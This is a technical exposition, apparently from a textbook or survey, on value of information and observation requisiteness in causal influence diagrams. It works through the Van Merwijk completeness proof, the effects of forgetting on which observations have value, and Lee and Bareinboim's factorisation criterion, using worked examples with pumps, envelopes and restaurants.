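The diagram is soluble. At D₂ the agent has forgotten D₁, but it sees V and X, which block every path from the rule at D₁ to U. Repeated deletion removes nothing. For example, V → D₂ stays because the path V → W ← Q → U is active when the agent sees W. By the theorem, X therefore has value for D₁ in some model.

The single-decision construction does not produce such a model. It uses the info path X → U and the control path D₁ → V → D₂ → U. X is a fair bit, V copies D₁, and U is 1 if D₂ = X. The agent is meant to copy X at D₁ so that V carries it to D₂, but it observes X again at D₂. It can therefore choose D₂ = X whatever it did at D₁, so it gets a utility of 1 with or without observing X at D₁.

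The model therefore has to reward the agent for passing V on at D₂.

### Two envelopes

The repair uses the part of the diagram that the matching game did not use. Let Q be two independent fair bits, Q₀ and Q₁, written on cards in sealed envelopes 0 and 1. At D₁ the agent opens one envelope. V is its number and W is the bit on its card. At D₂ the agent names an envelope i and a bit b. It earns 1 if i = X and another 1 if b = Qᵢ.

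An agent that sees X at D₁ opens envelope X, then reports its number and card. The agent always earns 2, the maximum.

If the agent does not see X at D₁, its choice of envelope cannot depend on X. Suppose it opens envelope 0. The table gives the expected utility of each possible report at D₂.

| Report at D₂ | X = 0 | X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope 0, with the card seen | 2 | 1 |
| Envelope 0, with the opposite card | 1 | 0 |
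| Envelope 1, with either card | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The agent knows X by the time it reports, so it can pick the best entry in each column. If X = 0, it reports what it saw and earns 2. If X = 1, it names the unopened envelope and guesses the card, which earns 1.5 on average. The best expected utility is ½ · 2 + ½ · 1.5 = 1.75. Opening envelope 1 gives the same result by symmetry, and randomising cannot help. Seeing X at D₁ is therefore worth 0.25.

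A shorter argument also shows that the value is positive and, unlike the longer one, it generalises. To earn 2 every time, the agent must always be right about the card, which requires naming the envelope it opened, and must also always name envelope X. It can do both only if it always opens envelope X, which it cannot do without seeing X at D₁.

Van Merwijk and colleagues, who use nearly the same model, solve D₂ first and say that the agent should always report the bit it has seen. The table shows that this is right only if the agent opened the correct envelope. If it opened the wrong one, reporting the bit it saw earns 1 and guessing earns 1.5. If the reward for the card were 3 instead of 1, reporting that bit would be best in both cases (3 against 2.5 after opening the wrong envelope). X would then be worth 0.5, since the best expected utility would be 4 with it and 3.5 without. Completeness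 only requires X to have positive value, so equal rewards are enough.

Solubility lets us fill in such a table before knowing the rule at D₁. Without the arrow V → D₂, the diagram would be insoluble. The agent would see a card at D₂ but not the number of the envelope it came from, and the best report would depend on how the agent had chosen the envelope. In this small model the totals would still be 2 and 1.75, because the agent can plan both rules together. But a general proof that settles the last decision first could not do so without already knowing the earlier rule.

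### Systems

Van Merwijk and colleagues extend the repair to any number of decisions. Their basic unit is a *system*, which is the set of paths that can make an observation X useful at a decision D:

- a control path from D to a utility
- an info path from X to the same utility
- for each collider on the info path, a shortest directed path from the collider to D, through which the agent learns about the collider

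Every requisite observation has a system. In the envelope game, the system for X → D₁ consists of the control path D₁ → V → D₂ → U and the info path X → U. The system for V → D₂ has the control path D₂ → U, the info path V → W ← Q → U, and the collider path W → D₂.

Solubility limits where other decisions can appear in a system. Let Q be the hidden common cause nearest the utility on the info path. X itself may be a decision, but no other decision can lie between X and Q, or on a path from a collider to D. The rule for such a decision would have an active path to the utility given everything the agent knows at D, which solubility forbids. Any other decision in the system must come after D, and the agent must see some variable on D's control path when making it.

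Carey and colleagues give an insoluble example in which an earlier decision gives the answer away. The arrows are:

- X → W ← Q → U
- X → D₁ and W → D₁
- X → D₂, D₁ → D₂ and D₂ → U

Let X and Q be fair bits, let W = X ⊕ Q, and let U be 1 if D₂ = Q. The agent sees both X and W at D₁, so it can choose D₁ = X ⊕ W, which equals Q, and copy D₁ at D₂. Observing X at D₂ therefore has no value, although the agent would need X there to work out Q if D₁ were a chance node that copied W. Carey and colleagues find a different model of this graph in which observing X at D₂ has value because D₁ has too few actions to pass on the whole answer.

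Adding the arrow W → D₂ makes the diagram soluble. The agent gets W directly, so the arrow D₁ → D₂ is nonrequisite and no system needs it. The model can therefore allow only one action at D₁, so the agent cannot send itself a message. At D₂ the agent earns 1 with X and 0.5 without it. Restricting D₁ to one action would not work in the insoluble version, because information about W reaches D₂ only through D₁ there.

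### A tree of systems

When a system's path runs through another decision, the agent needs a reason to pass the message on there. The proof provides one by giving that decision a system of its own. The construction starts with a system for X → D and adds a child system for each arrow on the system's paths that leads into another decision. The same step is repeated for the children until every such arrow has a system. The result is a *tree of systems*. In the envelope game, the root is the system for X → D₁, and its only child is the system for V → D₂.

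The proof uses only arrows that survive repeated deletion, so the next system always exists. It might not exist if the arrows had been tested only once. In the earlier example with a remembered leak and tags of different costs, L → D₁ passed its first test, but its control path runs through D₁ → D₂, which has no info path and therefore no system.

The process ends because each child's decision lies downstream of its parent's, and a graph has only finitely many decisions. This, too, depends on solubility. Consider the original tag diagram, L → D₁ → D₂ → U with L → U, where the technician forgets the leak:

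1. The system for L → D₁ has the control path D₁ → D₂ → U, so D₁ → D₂ needs a system.
2. The only info path for D₁ → D₂ is D₁ ← L → U. It contains the arrow L → D₁, which needs a system.
3. That system again contains D₁ → D₂, and the process never ends.

The technician has a reason to read the tag only if it carries information about the leak, and a reason to make it carry that information only if someone will read it. This method of proof therefore fails, but the morning observation can still have value, since it was worth 0.5 in the pump example.

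### Changing the graph without losing value

A variable may lie on several paths and have a different job on each. In the example that van Merwijk and colleagues use, the agent does not see the envelope's number and the card as separate variables at D₂. It sees one variable that contains both. A simplified version of their graph, with Y for this variable, has these arrows:

- X → D₁ → Y → D₂ → U
- Y ← Q → U
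- X → D₂ and X → U

Y carries the agent's choice at D₁ to D₂, and it also carries information about Q. The model is easier to build if V and W do these jobs separately. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore build it on a tidier graph G′ and transfer it to the original graph G. The transfer relies on a *homomorphism*, a map that sends each node of G′ to the node of G it came from. It has to meet four conditions:

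- Each node maps to a node of the same type.
- Each arrow in G′ maps to an arrow in G, unless both its ends map to the same node.
- If G has an arrow from N to a decision D, then G′ has an arrow from every copy of N to every copy of D.
- Any two copies of the same decision have an arrow between them.

To transfer a model from G′ to G, let each chance or decision variable in G hold the values of all its copies, and let each utility in G be the sum of its copies. Here Y becomes the pair (V, W). The last two conditions ensure that the agent has the same information in both graphs and can coordinate its choices in the same way. Each policy on G′ then corresponds to exactly one policy on G, with the same expected utility.

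Value of information carries over as well. Suppose X′ → D′ is an arrow in G′ that maps to X → D, and that X′ has positive value for D′. Removing X → D from G corresponds to removing every arrow from a copy of X to a copy of D in G′. This costs at least as much as removing X′ → D′ alone, so

max in G = max in G′ > max in G′ without X′ → D′ ≥ max in G′ without any of those arrows = max in G without X → D

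There is always a homomorphism from the new graph to G after three kinds of edit. The first is deleting a node, which is equivalent to giving its variable a single possible value in G. The second is copying a node together with its arrows, as long as copies of a chance or decision node have arrows between them. The third is removing an arrow into a chance or utility node, which is equivalent to choosing a distribution that ignores that parent.

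Removing an arrow into a decision is not allowed because it takes away information that the agent has in the original problem. For example, if the technician remembers the leak and the tags are free, the morning observation has no value. Removing the memory arrow L → D₂ would make the observation worth 0.5, and the transfer would wrongly give it value in the original graph.

Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that if G is soluble, every graph with a homomorphism to G is soluble too. The edits therefore cannot introduce any forgetting that would undermine the rest of the proof.

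### Keeping the systems apart

The proof edits the graph until the tree is in what van Merwijk and colleagues call *normal form*. Each variable then has only one place in the tree, except where paths have to meet. Every info path begins with an arrow out of the observation. Apart from arrows into decisions, which have to stay, no arrow touches the tree unless it belongs to one of the systems. (The root observation and its decision are exempt from this last rule.)

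The graph with Y needs three changes:

1. U belongs to both systems, so copy it to get U₁ and U₂.
2. The info path for Y → D₂ is Y ← Q → U₂, which begins with an arrow into Y. Copy Y to get V and W, with an arrow V → W. The info path becomes V → W ← Q → U₂.
3. Copying has produced arrows that neither system uses, namely Q → V, D₁ → W, Q → U₁ and X → U₂. Remove them.

This gives the envelope diagram with two utility nodes. U₁ rewards naming the right envelope, and U₂ rewards stating the right card. Their sum is the original single utility U.

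The second change gives the agent a reason to pass on its earlier choice. If Y revealed Q and the agent earned 1 for reporting Q, the agent could ignore the part of Y that came from D₁. With V → W ← Q, the envelope number determines which card the agent sees, so the agent has to repeat the number to be sure of a correct report.

Normal form also prevents the agent from learning a system's hidden values elsewhere. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that, given what the agent observes at a decision D from D's own system and the colliders it can learn about in the systems below, its remaining observations at D carry no information about the hidden variables in D's system. Their proof uses another consequence of solubility, that the agent sees at D any variable in D's system that it saw at an earlier decision. The agent therefore cannot learn anything new about the system from an earlier action.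 Carey and colleagues' insoluble example violates this condition because the agent sees W at D₁ but not at D₂.

### From the last decision to the first

In the general model, every system has its own reward. If the info path runs directly from the observation to the utility, the agent earns the reward by reproducing the observation. Otherwise, the system uses a version of the envelope game, with one envelope for each message the agent might have to pass on.

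The number of envelopes can grow quickly. A report in the original game consists of one of two numbers and one of two cards, so four reports are possible. If the agent had to pass this report on at a third decision, the game there would need four envelopes, and a report from that game would have eight possible values.

Info paths with several colliders combine the envelopes with the exclusive-or construction. An example is the info path V → C₁ ← F → C₂ ← Q → U, where F and Q are random two-bit strings with positions numbered 0 and 1. C₁ is the bit of F at position V, and C₂ is the bitwise exclusive-or of F and Q. The agent sees V, C₁ and C₂.

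Suppose V = 1, F = 01 and Q = 10. Then C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 11. At position 1, the agent can calculate Q's bit as 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, which is correct. At position 0, it would need the first bit of F, which it has not seen, so Q's bit there is equally likely to be 0 or 1. As with the envelopes, the agent can be sure of only one bit of Q, and V determines which.

An agent with all its observations can earn the full reward in every system at once, by passing on each message and reporting the one bit it knows. No policy can earn more, so a policy is optimal only if it earns every reward with certainty. The proof then works through the decisions in reverse:

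1. Start with a system that has no children. Its paths contain no other decisions, and all the chance variables on them behave as the model specifies. The agent can be sure of the reward only by reporting the right position and the bit it knows there.
2. Move to the parent system. Under an optimal policy, the agent passes messages on faithfully at every later decision on this system's paths. Those decisions now behave like chance nodes that copy, so the same argument applies.
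3. Continue to the root. To be sure of the reward there, the agent's choice at D must always agree with X.

In this model X is a fair bit, and the agent's other observations at D are independent of it. Without seeing X, the agent cannot always match it, so the best expected utility falls. X therefore has positive value for D in the normal-form graph, and the homomorphism transfers that value to the original graph, which completes the proof.

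In an insoluble diagram, the first step can fail because an optimal policy need not pass messages on in any fixed way. For example, the technician who forgets the leak can swap the meanings of red and green and do equally well, as long as both rules change together. The agent in the envelope game cannot swap the numbers in this way, because V determines which card it sees.

The theorem requires a chance variable only at the root, where the model has to make X random. Further down the tree, an observation can be an earlier decision. If V were removed, the agent observed D₁ directly at D₂, and the arrow D₁ → W replaced V → W, the envelope game would still work, because the agent's choice at D₁ would still vary with X and so provide a message to pass on.

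## How forgetting changes which observations have value

Whether an observation survives the deletion test depends on what else the agent knows at that decision. Removing one memory arrow can therefore let another observation survive the test or cause it to fail. In the next two examples, the technician sees something in the morning, and the two versions differ only in whether the technician remembers it in the evening.

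### A gauge that helps only if the technician forgets

One of two pumps is leaking, with equal probability for each. In the morning, the technician sees which one it is (X) and reports it to head office (D₁), which pays 1 for a correct report (U₁). The technician keeps no copy. In the evening, a gauge (W) points to the leaking pump with probability 0.9. The technician then shuts down one pump (D₂) and earns 1 if it is the leaking one (U₂). The arrows are:

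- X → D₁, X → U₁ and D₁ → U₁
- X → W, W → D₂, X → U₂ and D₂ → U₂

A technician who remembers the leak has the extra arrow X → D₂.

Both versions are soluble. In the evening, the technician can affect only U₂. Every path from the morning rule to U₂ has a collider at D₁ or U₁, and the technician sees neither in the evening. The report needs its own utility because the diagram would be insoluble if the report also affected U₂ and the technician forgot it.

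If the technician remembers the leak, the known set for testing W → D₂ is {X, D₂}. X blocks the path W ← X → U₂, so the test deletes the arrow. If the technician forgets the leak, the known set is only {D₂}, which leaves the path active, so the arrow stays. The report earns 1 in every case, so the table gives only the best expected value of U₂.

| | With the gauge | Without the gauge | Value of the gauge |
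|---|---|---|---|
| Leak remembered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leak forgotten | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The zero in the first row holds in every model with this graph, whereas the 0.4 depends on the gauge's accuracy.

The gauge and the memory are substitutes, a term *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) uses for signals that are each worth less the more of the others one has. The paper's simplest case works like the two exact gauges in the earlier example.

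### A fact that is useless without the memory

Now suppose the technician cannot see the leak directly. A panel has one light for each pump, but its wires may be crossed, in which case the light for the wrong pump comes on. Q is the leaking pump, Z is whether the wires are crossed, and C is the light that comes on. Z and Q are independent fair bits. If 0 stands for left or uncrossed and 1 for right or crossed, then C = Z ⊕ Q.

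In the morning, the technician sees the light and reports it to head office, again for a payoff of 1 if the report is correct. In the evening, the technician finds out whether the wires are crossed and shuts down a pump. The arrows are:

- Z → C and Q → C
- C → D₁, C → U₁ and D₁ → U₁
- Z → D₂, Q → U₂ and D₂ → U₂

Remembering the light adds C → D₂. Both versions are soluble for the same reason as before.

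The relevant path for Z → D₂ is Z → C ← Q → U₂, which has a collider at C. If the technician remembers the light, C is in the known set, the path is active, and the test keeps the arrow. If the technician forgets it, the collider blocks the path because the technician knows neither C nor its two descendants, D₁ and U₁, in the evening, so the test deletes the arrow.

| | Wiring seen | Wiring not seen | Value of seeing the wiring |
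|---|---|---|---|
| Light remembered | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Light forgotten | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

As in the earlier exclusive-or example, the technician needs both facts to work out Q, so the wiring and the light are complements.

Forgetting the fork in the first example opened a path, whereas forgetting the collider in this example closes one. An analyst who assumes perfect recall for an agent that forgets can therefore dismiss an observation that the agent needs, or assign value to one that it cannot use.

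### Raising and lowering the value of other observations

Let V(S) be the best expected utility when the agent has the observations S at D₂, and nothing else about the problem changes. The effect of remembering X on the value of W is

I = [V(X, W) − V(X)] − [V(W) − V(neither)]

The value of I is −0.4 for the leak and the gauge, because remembering the leak is worth 0.5 to a technician without the gauge and 0.1 to one who has it. For the light and the wiring, I is +0.5. Swapping X and W leaves I unchanged, so each observation changes the other's value by the same amount.

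An extra observation never lowers a single agent's best expected utility, so V(X, W) is at least V(W), which gives

I ≥ −[V(X) − V(neither)]

A memory can thus reduce the value of another observation by at most the memory's value on its own. The light has no value on its own, so remembering it may raise the value of other observations but cannot reduce it.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, prove a similar result for a single decision with finitely many actions. One signal can lower the value of another only if the first can change the best action by itself. Their example has three states, three actions and two noisy signals. They keep the payoffs and the accuracy of the signals fixed, and change only the agent's initial beliefs:

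| Initial probabilities of the three states | Can the first signal change the best action by itself? | Value of the second signal alone | Its value after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11, 2/11, 8/11 | no | 0.068 | 0.085 |
| 1/4, 1/6, 7/12 | yes | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 | yes | 2.5 | 0.094 |

In the first row, the first signal makes one state less likely without changing the best action. The agent then mainly needs to distinguish the other two states, which the second signal helps it do. In the last row, both signals help with the same choice, and the first is usually enough to decide it. The middle row shows that a signal can change the best action and still make the other signal more valuable.

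The payoffs can also reverse the effect. Chen and Waggoner describe two signals that each reveal the same bit, and that also reveal a second bit if the agent combines them by exclusive-or. Suppose the agent must guess both bits, and a correct guess is worth 2 for the first bit and 1 for the second. Either signal alone adds 1, and the other then adds 0.5. With the payoffs reversed, the gains are 0.5 and then 1. The graph is the same in both cases, so when the test keeps both observations, it cannot show whether forgetting one makes the other more or less valuable.

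The guarantee that more information cannot hurt applies to an agent with no opponents. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note in *What You Earn from What You Learn* that better recall can make a player worse off in a two-player game.

It also applies only to observations, because an extra decision can lower the best payoff an agent can earn. Lee and Bareinboim give an example in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*. An agent sees a fair bit C and sets a variable D₁. The environment then sets another variable B, which equals a hidden fair coin whenever D₁ = C. The payoff is 1 if B matches the coin or C = 1. An agent that sets only D₁ can copy C and always earn 1. If it also sets B, then B no longer depends on the coin, and the agent can earn at most 0.75 on average.

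### Remembering one's own decision

The original tag diagram, L → D₁ → D₂ → U with L → U, has the same pattern as the gauge example. Seeing the tag in the evening is worth 0.5 if the technician has forgotten the leak, and nothing if the technician remembers it. The graph test gives the same result. It deletes D₁ → D₂ when the diagram includes L → D₂, as it did when the tags had different costs, but keeps D₁ → D₂ when L → D₂ is absent, because the path D₁ ← L → U is then active.

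Unlike the gauge, the tag has no fixed accuracy. How informative it is depends on the technician's own morning rule, which is why the version with forgetting is insoluble. Carey and colleagues chose this graph because no existing criterion settled whether remembering D₁ could have value. The completeness theorem for soluble diagrams does not cover this case, both because the diagram is insoluble and because D₁ is a decision.

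A remembered decision can stand in for a forgotten observation in the other two examples as well. Suppose the technician keeps a copy of the morning report but forgets everything else. This adds D₁ → D₂. In the first example, a correct report names the leaking pump, so the gauge is again worth nothing. In the second, it names the light, so seeing the wiring is again worth 0.5. Reporting correctly also earns the payment from head office, so keeping the copy costs nothing. (Deliberately choosing an action so that it can serve as a note is a matter of control as well as information.)

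A decision may preserve only part of the information it was based on. In the earlier example with three pumps and two tag colours, seeing the tag in the evening is worth 1/3 to a technician who has forgotten the leak, while seeing the leak instead is worth 2/3.

Lee and Bareinboim prove that this ordering holds in general. If a decision observes an earlier decision, letting it instead observe what the earlier decision observed does not lower the best expected utility. Their proof relies on the fact that some optimal policy never randomises.

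### Why deterministic policies are enough

Fix the rules at every decision except D. The expected utility then has the form

Σₒ Σₐ π(a | o) · v(o, a)

where o ranges over the possible observations at D and a over its actions. The number v(o, a) depends on the model and the other rules, but not on the rule at D. For each o, the inner sum is a weighted average of the values v(o, a), and an average can't exceed its largest term. The agent can therefore put all the weight on one best action without losing anything. Doing this at each decision in turn converts any policy into a deterministic one that is at least as good. The argument works for insoluble diagrams too, because it does not require the best rule at D to be independent of the others.

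The argument for deterministic rules requires that the agent can change the rule at D without changing the others. Suppose an agent makes two decisions with no observations, and earns 1 if the two actions differ and 0 otherwise. With separate rules, the agent can choose 0 at one decision and 1 at the other. If both decisions must follow a single rule that chooses 1 with probability p, the expected utility is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 for either deterministic rule and at most 0.5, at p = 0.5. Berker and colleagues therefore rule out absent-mindedness, where the agent cannot tell which of several decisions it is facing, before they restrict attention to deterministic strategies.

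### Implied decisions

Under a deterministic policy, anyone who knows the policy and what the agent observed at a decision can work out what it did there. Lee and Bareinboim extend d-separation to use this fact. They start with a set S of known variables, add every decision whose observations are all in the set, and repeat until nothing more can be added. The added decisions are implied by S, and the enlarged set is written ⌈S⌉. If ⌈S⌉ d-separates two variables, they are independent given S under every deterministic policy, even if S alone does not d-separate them.

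This explains why the ordinary test keeps the worthless arrow D₁ → D₂ in the earlier diagram D₁ → D₂ → U with D₁ → U. The test uses only {D₂} as the known set. But D₁ has no observations, so a deterministic rule for D₁ is a fixed action, and the agent learns nothing by seeing it. D₁ is therefore always implied, and ⌈{D₂}⌉ = {D₁, D₂}.

Suppose U is 1 if the actions at D₁ and D₂ match and 0 otherwise. If the agent tosses a coin to choose at D₁, seeing the result at D₂ raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 1. But it can also get 1 without any memory by choosing 0 both times. The observation therefore has zero value, since it helps only if the agent randomizes unnecessarily.

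More generally, if the agent remembers everything it observed at an earlier decision, remembering the decision itself adds no value. With perfect recall, this applies to every past decision at once. For example, at month three, the pig breeder who keeps records can infer the first treatment decision from the first test result, then infer the second from that decision and the first two test results. The breeder could therefore leave both treatments out of the month-three records and still earn 729 kroner.

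The ordinary test keeps the arrows from those treatments, because each treatment affects the pig's hidden health and so the sale price. Dropping them reduces the possible histories at month three from 32 to 8, and the deterministic rules from 2³², about 4.3 billion, to 2⁸ = 256. But without these arrows the diagram is insoluble, because the best rule for month three then depends on how the breeder chose the earlier treatments. An analyst therefore needs them to solve the decisions one at a time, starting from the last.

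All this assumes that the agent knows its own policy and carries it out without error. Suppose the first action in the matching game comes out wrong 10% of the time. The actual action is then a chance variable, which the agent cannot infer with certainty from its intention. The agent can always match the action if it observes it, but only 90% of the time if it relies on its intention, so the observation is worth 0.1.

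If other observations already imply an earlier decision, observing its effects can have no value, just as observing the decision itself can have none. In one of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, the agent sees A at both decisions and also sees B at the second. B is relevant to the payoff only because D₁ affects both. If the agent has forgotten D₁, the ordinary test keeps B because the path B ← D₁ → U is active. But A implies D₁, so B has no value. The general criterion for insoluble diagrams, such as this one, uses implied decisions to rule out observations that the ordinary test keeps.

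A past decision is not implied if the agent has forgotten something it depended on, but remembering that decision may still have no value in a particular model. Carey and colleagues compare two models of the tag diagram with the extra arrow D₁ → U. L is a fair bit in both. In the first, U is 1 when D₂ = D₁, so the agent can fix both actions in advance and remembering D₁ has no value. In the second, U is 1 when D₂ = L, and remembering D₁ is worth 0.5, as in the pump example.

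The memory also has value in a slightly modified version of the first model. Suppose the agent earns 1 if D₂ = D₁ and another 1 if D₁ = L. With the memory, it can copy L at D₁, repeat the action at D₂ and earn 2. Without the memory, it can copy L and then guess, or fix both actions in advance, and either way it earns 1.5 on average. The reward for matching L gives the agent a reason to vary its first action, so it now gains 0.5 from remembering that action.

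## Ruling out observations when the diagram is not soluble

Two simple tests can rule out observations in any diagram, soluble or not. If no directed path leads from a decision to a utility, the agent needs no observations at that decision. The agent also loses nothing by dropping a nonrequisite observation, as the argument for repeated deletion showed. Lee and Bareinboim, who assume a single utility node, prove that one pass applies both tests in full if the analyst handles each decision before the ones upstream of it.

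They also prove that the two tests are exact for whether removing an observation can change the expected utility of some policy, which is a different question from whether the observation has value of information. Here, removing an observation from a decision means that the agent still chooses each action there as often as before, averaged over the missing observation. If a diagram passes both tests everywhere, then some model has a policy whose expected utility changes whenever anything is removed in this way. That policy need not be optimal. In the earlier matching game on D₁ → D₂ → U with D₁ → U, for example, only an agent that randomises at D₁ does worse when it can't see D₁ at D₂.

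Value of information compares only the best policies, so a stronger criterion has to use the fact that the agent is optimising.

### Arrows that survive because of each other

Besides implied decisions, the simple tests also miss shared signals. Suppose the film star who picks a restaurant on two nights and forgets the first choice has two restaurants to choose from. A coin toss decides which of them puts up a poster, and the star sees the poster (A) on both nights. The star earns 1 for picking the same restaurant twice. The arrows are A → D₁, A → D₂, D₁ → U and D₂ → U.

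The test keeps A → D₁ only because the path A → D₂ → U is active, and it keeps A → D₂ only because the path A → D₁ → U is active. Adding implied decisions to the known set doesn't help, since neither night's choice can be worked out without the poster.

Yet the poster has no value in any model with this graph. For any pair of rules, let v(a) be the expected utility when the poster shows restaurant a. The overall expected utility is ½v(0) + ½v(1), which can't exceed the larger of v(0) and v(1). The star can therefore do at least as well by ignoring the poster and acting on both nights as if it showed the restaurant with the larger v(a). This works because the poster affects only the star's choices.

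To improve, the star has to change both rules together. If the star ignores the poster on the first night but follows it on the second, the choices match only half the time. A test that changes one rule while holding the other constant can't detect this improvement.

Replacing a variable with its best value in this way is called fixing. The best value may depend on something else the agent sees. Suppose the star also sees the weather (C) on both nights, the weather affects how much each choice is worth, and one restaurant is more likely to advertise when it rains. The star can then choose a best pretend poster a*(c) for each kind of weather, and will pretend the same thing on both nights. An agent can also fix a variable according to the value of one of that variable's effects, as in one of Lee and Bareinboim's examples.

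### The conditions for factorising expected utility

Lee and Bareinboim's criterion generalises this argument to several observations and decisions at once. The analyst starts with a diagram that already passes the two simple tests, and chooses:

- T, the target decisions, which will lose some of their observations
- F, the variables to fix, which must include every observation to be removed and may include others
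- K, the targets' remaining observations, apart from any that are themselves targets
- H, a set of hidden background causes, which may be empty
- an order ≺ of all the variables in T, K and F

The choice must meet three conditions, which Carey and colleagues call LB-factorizability, after Lee and Bareinboim's initials. As before, Π_D is the choice of rule at D, and ⌈S⌉ is S together with the decisions it implies. A subscript ≺C restricts a set to its members that come before C in the order.

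**I.** {Π_D : D ∈ T} ⊥ U | ⌈T ∪ K⌉

Given the target actions and the kept observations, the choice of target rules carries no further information about the utility.

**II.** For every C in K, C ⊥ {Π_D : D ∈ T≺C} ∪ F≺C ∪ H | ⌈(T ∪ K)≺C⌉

Each kept observation is independent of the earlier target rules, the earlier variables in F and the hidden causes, given the earlier target actions and the earlier kept observations.

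**III.** For every D in T, (T ∪ K ∪ F)≺D contains all of D's observations and none of D's descendants.

Together these conditions allow the expected utility of any deterministic policy to be written as

Σₕ P(h) Σₜ,ₖ w(t, k) Σ_f [∏ P(z | earlier variables, h)] · [∏ π_D(d | observations at D)]

The first product has a factor for each variable Z in F, and the second has a factor for each target decision. The term w(t, k) is the expected utility, counting only cases where the kept observations equal k, if the target actions were set to t and all other rules stayed the same.

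Condition I keeps the variables in F out of the utility part of w(t, k). If it failed, the payoff could depend on the real value of something the agent was only pretending about. Condition II keeps the same variables out of the probability of the kept observations, so pretending a different value for F doesn't make k more or less likely. Condition III ensures that each target's factor is just its own decision rule, whose inputs all come earlier in the order.

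The variables in F then appear only in their own probabilities and as inputs to the target rules. The expected utility is an average over their values, so the agent does at least as well by using the best values.

### The closure condition

An agent that no longer sees a variable must still know what value to pretend it has. For each Z in F, let V_Z be a smallest set of earlier variables and hidden causes that fixes Z's probabilities in the formula. Starting from a set S, define fix(S) by repeating two steps until nothing changes:

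1. Add every decision whose observations are all in the set.
2. Add every Z in F for which all of V_Z, apart from hidden causes in H, is in the set.

Write Obs(D) for the observations at D. The closure condition is

Obs(D) ⊆ fix(Obs(D) \ F) for every D in T

If it holds along with conditions I to III, removing the variables in F from the observations of all the target decisions leaves the best expected utility unchanged in every model.

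The proof starts from an optimal deterministic policy. It picks the best combination of hidden causes h, then goes through F in order and picks the best value of each Z for every combination of the values in V_Z. Each target decision keeps its old rule but uses the chosen values in place of the missing observations. The closure condition guarantees that these values can be calculated from the decision's remaining observations. No replacement can lower the expected utility, and the original policy was already optimal, so the expected utility stays the same.

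The theorem is about removing a group of observations together, whereas value of information concerns one observation at a time. As with repeated deletion, if removing the whole group does not lower the maximum expected utility, each observation in it has zero value of information.

### The smallest case

In D₁ → D₂ → U with D₁ → U, both simple tests pass, although observing D₁ has no value. To remove it, let T = {D₂} and F = {D₁}, with K and H empty and D₁ first in the order. Carey and colleagues check this case as follows:

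- **Condition I.** D₁ is always implied here, so ⌈{D₂}⌉ = {D₁, D₂}. D₂ blocks the path Π₂ → D₂ → U. The path Π₂ → D₂ ← D₁ → U is open at the collider D₂, but D₁ blocks it.
- **Condition II.** There are no kept observations to check.
- **Condition III.** Only D₁ comes before D₂. It is D₂'s only observation and not its descendant.
- **Closure.** Without D₁, the agent observes nothing at D₂. But fix(∅) contains D₁, because D₁ has no observations, so it contains everything that D₂ used to observe.

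The matching game shows why the formula needs a deterministic policy. If the agent always chooses 0, then w(0) = 1 and the formula correctly gives an expected utility of 1. If the agent tosses a coin at D₁ and copies the result at D₂, its expected utility is still 1, but an action set from outside at D₂ would match the coin only half the time, so w(0) = w(1) = 0.5 and the formula gives 0.5.

The criterion can't remove D₁ in the original tag diagram, where L affects both D₁ and U. Because D₁ depends on the unseen L, ⌈{D₂}⌉ is only {D₂}, and the path Π₂ → D₂ ← D₁ ← L → U is active, so Condition I fails. This is the correct result, since seeing the tag was worth 0.5 in the pump example.

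### Removing two observations together

A larger example, adapted from Lee and Bareinboim, combines a shared signal with an implied decision. The arrows are:

- A → D₁, A → B, D₁ → B and C → B
- B → D₂ and C → D₂
- C → U, D₁ → U and D₂ → U

The agent sees A at the first decision, D₁, and B and C at the second, D₂. The diagram is not soluble because the agent doesn't see D₁ at D₂, and D₁ affects U directly. The simple tests don't rule out any observation. They can't rule out A → D₁ because of the path A → B → D₂ → U, or B → D₂ because of the path B ← D₁ → U.

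Neither A nor B has value. Let T = {D₁, D₂}, K = {C}, F = {A, B} and H = ∅, with the order A, C, D₁, B, D₂.

Condition I holds because the known set contains all of U's parents (C, D₁ and D₂), so every path into U is blocked. Condition II holds because the only variable before C is A, and A and C are independent, since every path between them contains an unobserved collider. Condition III holds because A comes before D₁, B and C come before D₂, and no descendant of a decision comes before that decision.

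The expected utility is then

Σₐ P(a) Σ_c,d₁,d₂ w(c, d₁, d₂) · π₁(d₁ | a) Σ_b P(b | a, c, d₁) · π₂(d₂ | b, c)

The agent can simplify its policy in three steps:

1. Nothing in the formula comes before A, so fix it at its best value, a*.
2. The rule at D₁ depends only on A, so D₁ becomes a constant action, d₁*.
3. The probability of B now depends only on C. For each c, fix B at its best value, b*(c).

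At D₂ the agent sees C, works out b*(c) and follows its old rule. In terms of the closure condition, fix(∅) = {A, D₁}, which contains D₁'s observation A, and fix({C}) contains A, B, C and D₁, which include both of D₂'s observations.

For example, let A and C be fair bits, let B copy D₁, and let U be 1 if D₂ = D₁ ⊕ C. One optimal policy copies A at D₁ and chooses B ⊕ C at D₂, which always earns 1. If the agent stopped seeing B but still copied A at D₁, it would earn 0.5. Fixing A at 0 makes D₁ always 0, so the agent can also pretend that B is 0 and choose D₂ = C, which again earns 1.

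If the graph also had an edge from A to U, condition I would fail, because the payoff would depend on the real A.

Suppose instead that C affects A. If A comes before C in the order, condition II fails because A and C are dependent. Putting C first avoids this, but then V_A = {C}. The agent doesn't see C at D₁, so it can't work out which value of A to pretend it saw, and the closure condition fails. A can have value in this graph: if A copies C and U is 1 when D₁ = C, seeing A is worth 0.5. If the agent also saw C at D₁, the closure condition would hold and the criterion would again remove both A and B.

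### Minimality under optimality

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result in terms of policy spaces. A policy space lists the variables that the agent sets and what it observes when setting each one. A smaller space has fewer observations or fewer decisions, and any variable the agent stops setting returns to its natural behaviour. A policy space is minimal under optimality if there is a model in which

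best expected utility in S′ < best expected utility in S, for every smaller space S′

where S is the original space. Lee and Bareinboim's name for the same property was non-redundancy under optimality. It asks for more than completeness does for value of information, because a single model has to make every smaller space worse, whereas completeness allows a different model for each observation.

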